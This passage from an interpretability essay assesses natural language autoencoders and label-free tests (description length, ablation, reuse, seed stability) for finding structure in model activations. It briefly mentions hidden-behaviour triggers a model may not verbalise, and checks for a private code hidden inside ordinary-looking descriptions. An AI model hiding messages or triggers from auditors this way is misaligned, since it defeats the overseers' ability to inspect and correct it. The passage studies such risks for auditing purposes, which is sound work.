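Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Some of that could be noise, and some could be structure that is hard to put into words. An NLA might describe one activation as "Tuesday" and another as "Wednesday" without showing that the days lie on a ring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently show the geometry of representations or the algorithm a model uses. They also suspect that a model may be unable to verbalise some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour,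 although this hasn't yet been an obstacle in their audits.

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders can leave things out, and they often make false claims about what the model has read. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the training, which scores each description against a single activation and so never requires the description to rule out other accounts of that activation.

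The two parts could also develop a private code inside ordinary-looking sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

A verbaliser could also succeed by repeating what the model had just read. Bazzani and Mossing found that long training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less informative about a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction displaced details useful to an auditor. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training reduced the number of false ones, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

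NLAs are good evidence that much of what a model represents can be put into English. They can't show that the model's representations match human concepts, because they can only produce English descriptions. Any structure that English has no words for would be in the part they fail to reconstruct.

### Measures that need no names

Researchers can also look for order without asking whether a person or a language model recognises it. Description length is the most natural measure, because an orderly structure can be described briefly in some language, which could be algebra or computer code instead of English. But a description a thousand times shorter than the weights it replaces might still be far too long for anyone to read.

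This measure is easy to cheat by leaving things out of the count. An NLA's description looks short, but turning it back into an activation takes most of a language model. A fair comparison has to count the decoder and the remaining error, and fix the coding scheme in advance. Bricken and colleagues found that counting bits didn't pick out the dictionaries that looked interpretable. The count may be at fault, but the ratings could also have been biased towards features with familiar names.

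Ablation tests whether the network depends on a feature, regardless of how people label it. Removing almost any large component does damage, so removing a feature should do more damage than removing a random direction with the same variance. It should also cause the particular change the researcher predicted. A weak effect doesn't show that the feature is unused. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism, removing one may change nothing, even though the network normally uses both.

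Testing whether features are reused across tasks would address the worry about fractured representations. A counting feature, for example, should matter for counting both pencils and chickens. A direction that is active on every token would also pass this test, so a good feature should have no effect on tasks that don't need it. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and a list based on school subjects could miss a regularity that all the subjects share.

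Any method without randomness automatically passes a test of stability across random seeds. Principal components, for example, come out the same every time from the same activations, whether or not the network uses them. SAEs trained with different seeds can also repeat the same mistake, as they do when absorption lowers the loss. Retraining the network as well as the SAE makes the test harder, because a feature then has to appear again in a different training run. But width and depth affect scores that compare networks, so those scores need a shuffled baseline like the one Gröger and colleagues used.

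A feature that passes all four tests would be hard to dismiss, particularly if the researchers set the thresholds before looking at the results.

### What would settle the dispute

Testing for convergence requires data that people haven't already organised. Researchers could build a simulated world with known natural latents, some familiar, like temperature, and others with no everyday equivalent. They could then train different kinds of network on it, each with different sensors. If good representations converge because of the structure of the world, the unfamiliar latents should appear in the networks as reliably as the familiar ones. If the familiar ones appear more reliably only in networks also trained on human text, the text probably explains the difference.

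The right features to teach are those that pass the label-free tests but get poor description scores. Researchers could randomly assign people to study examples of a real feature, examples from a random direction, or ordinary practice problems. Everyone would then predict how the network responds to new inputs. The experiment would need many more than four people, including some who aren't experts.

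The pessimistic claim is the hardest to test because failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists, and no general procedure can find the shortest one. Researchers can still measure how much of a feature's effect they can reproduce from descriptions of 10, 100 and 1,000 words, and from short programs. If a program reproduces the effect and the descriptions don't, English is the obstacle, and people may be able to learn the idea in another form. Researchers could also train a sparse or block-sparse dictionary on the part of each activation that an NLA fails to reconstruct. Stable, reused and causally important features in that part would be the best candidates for structure that people don't yet have words for.
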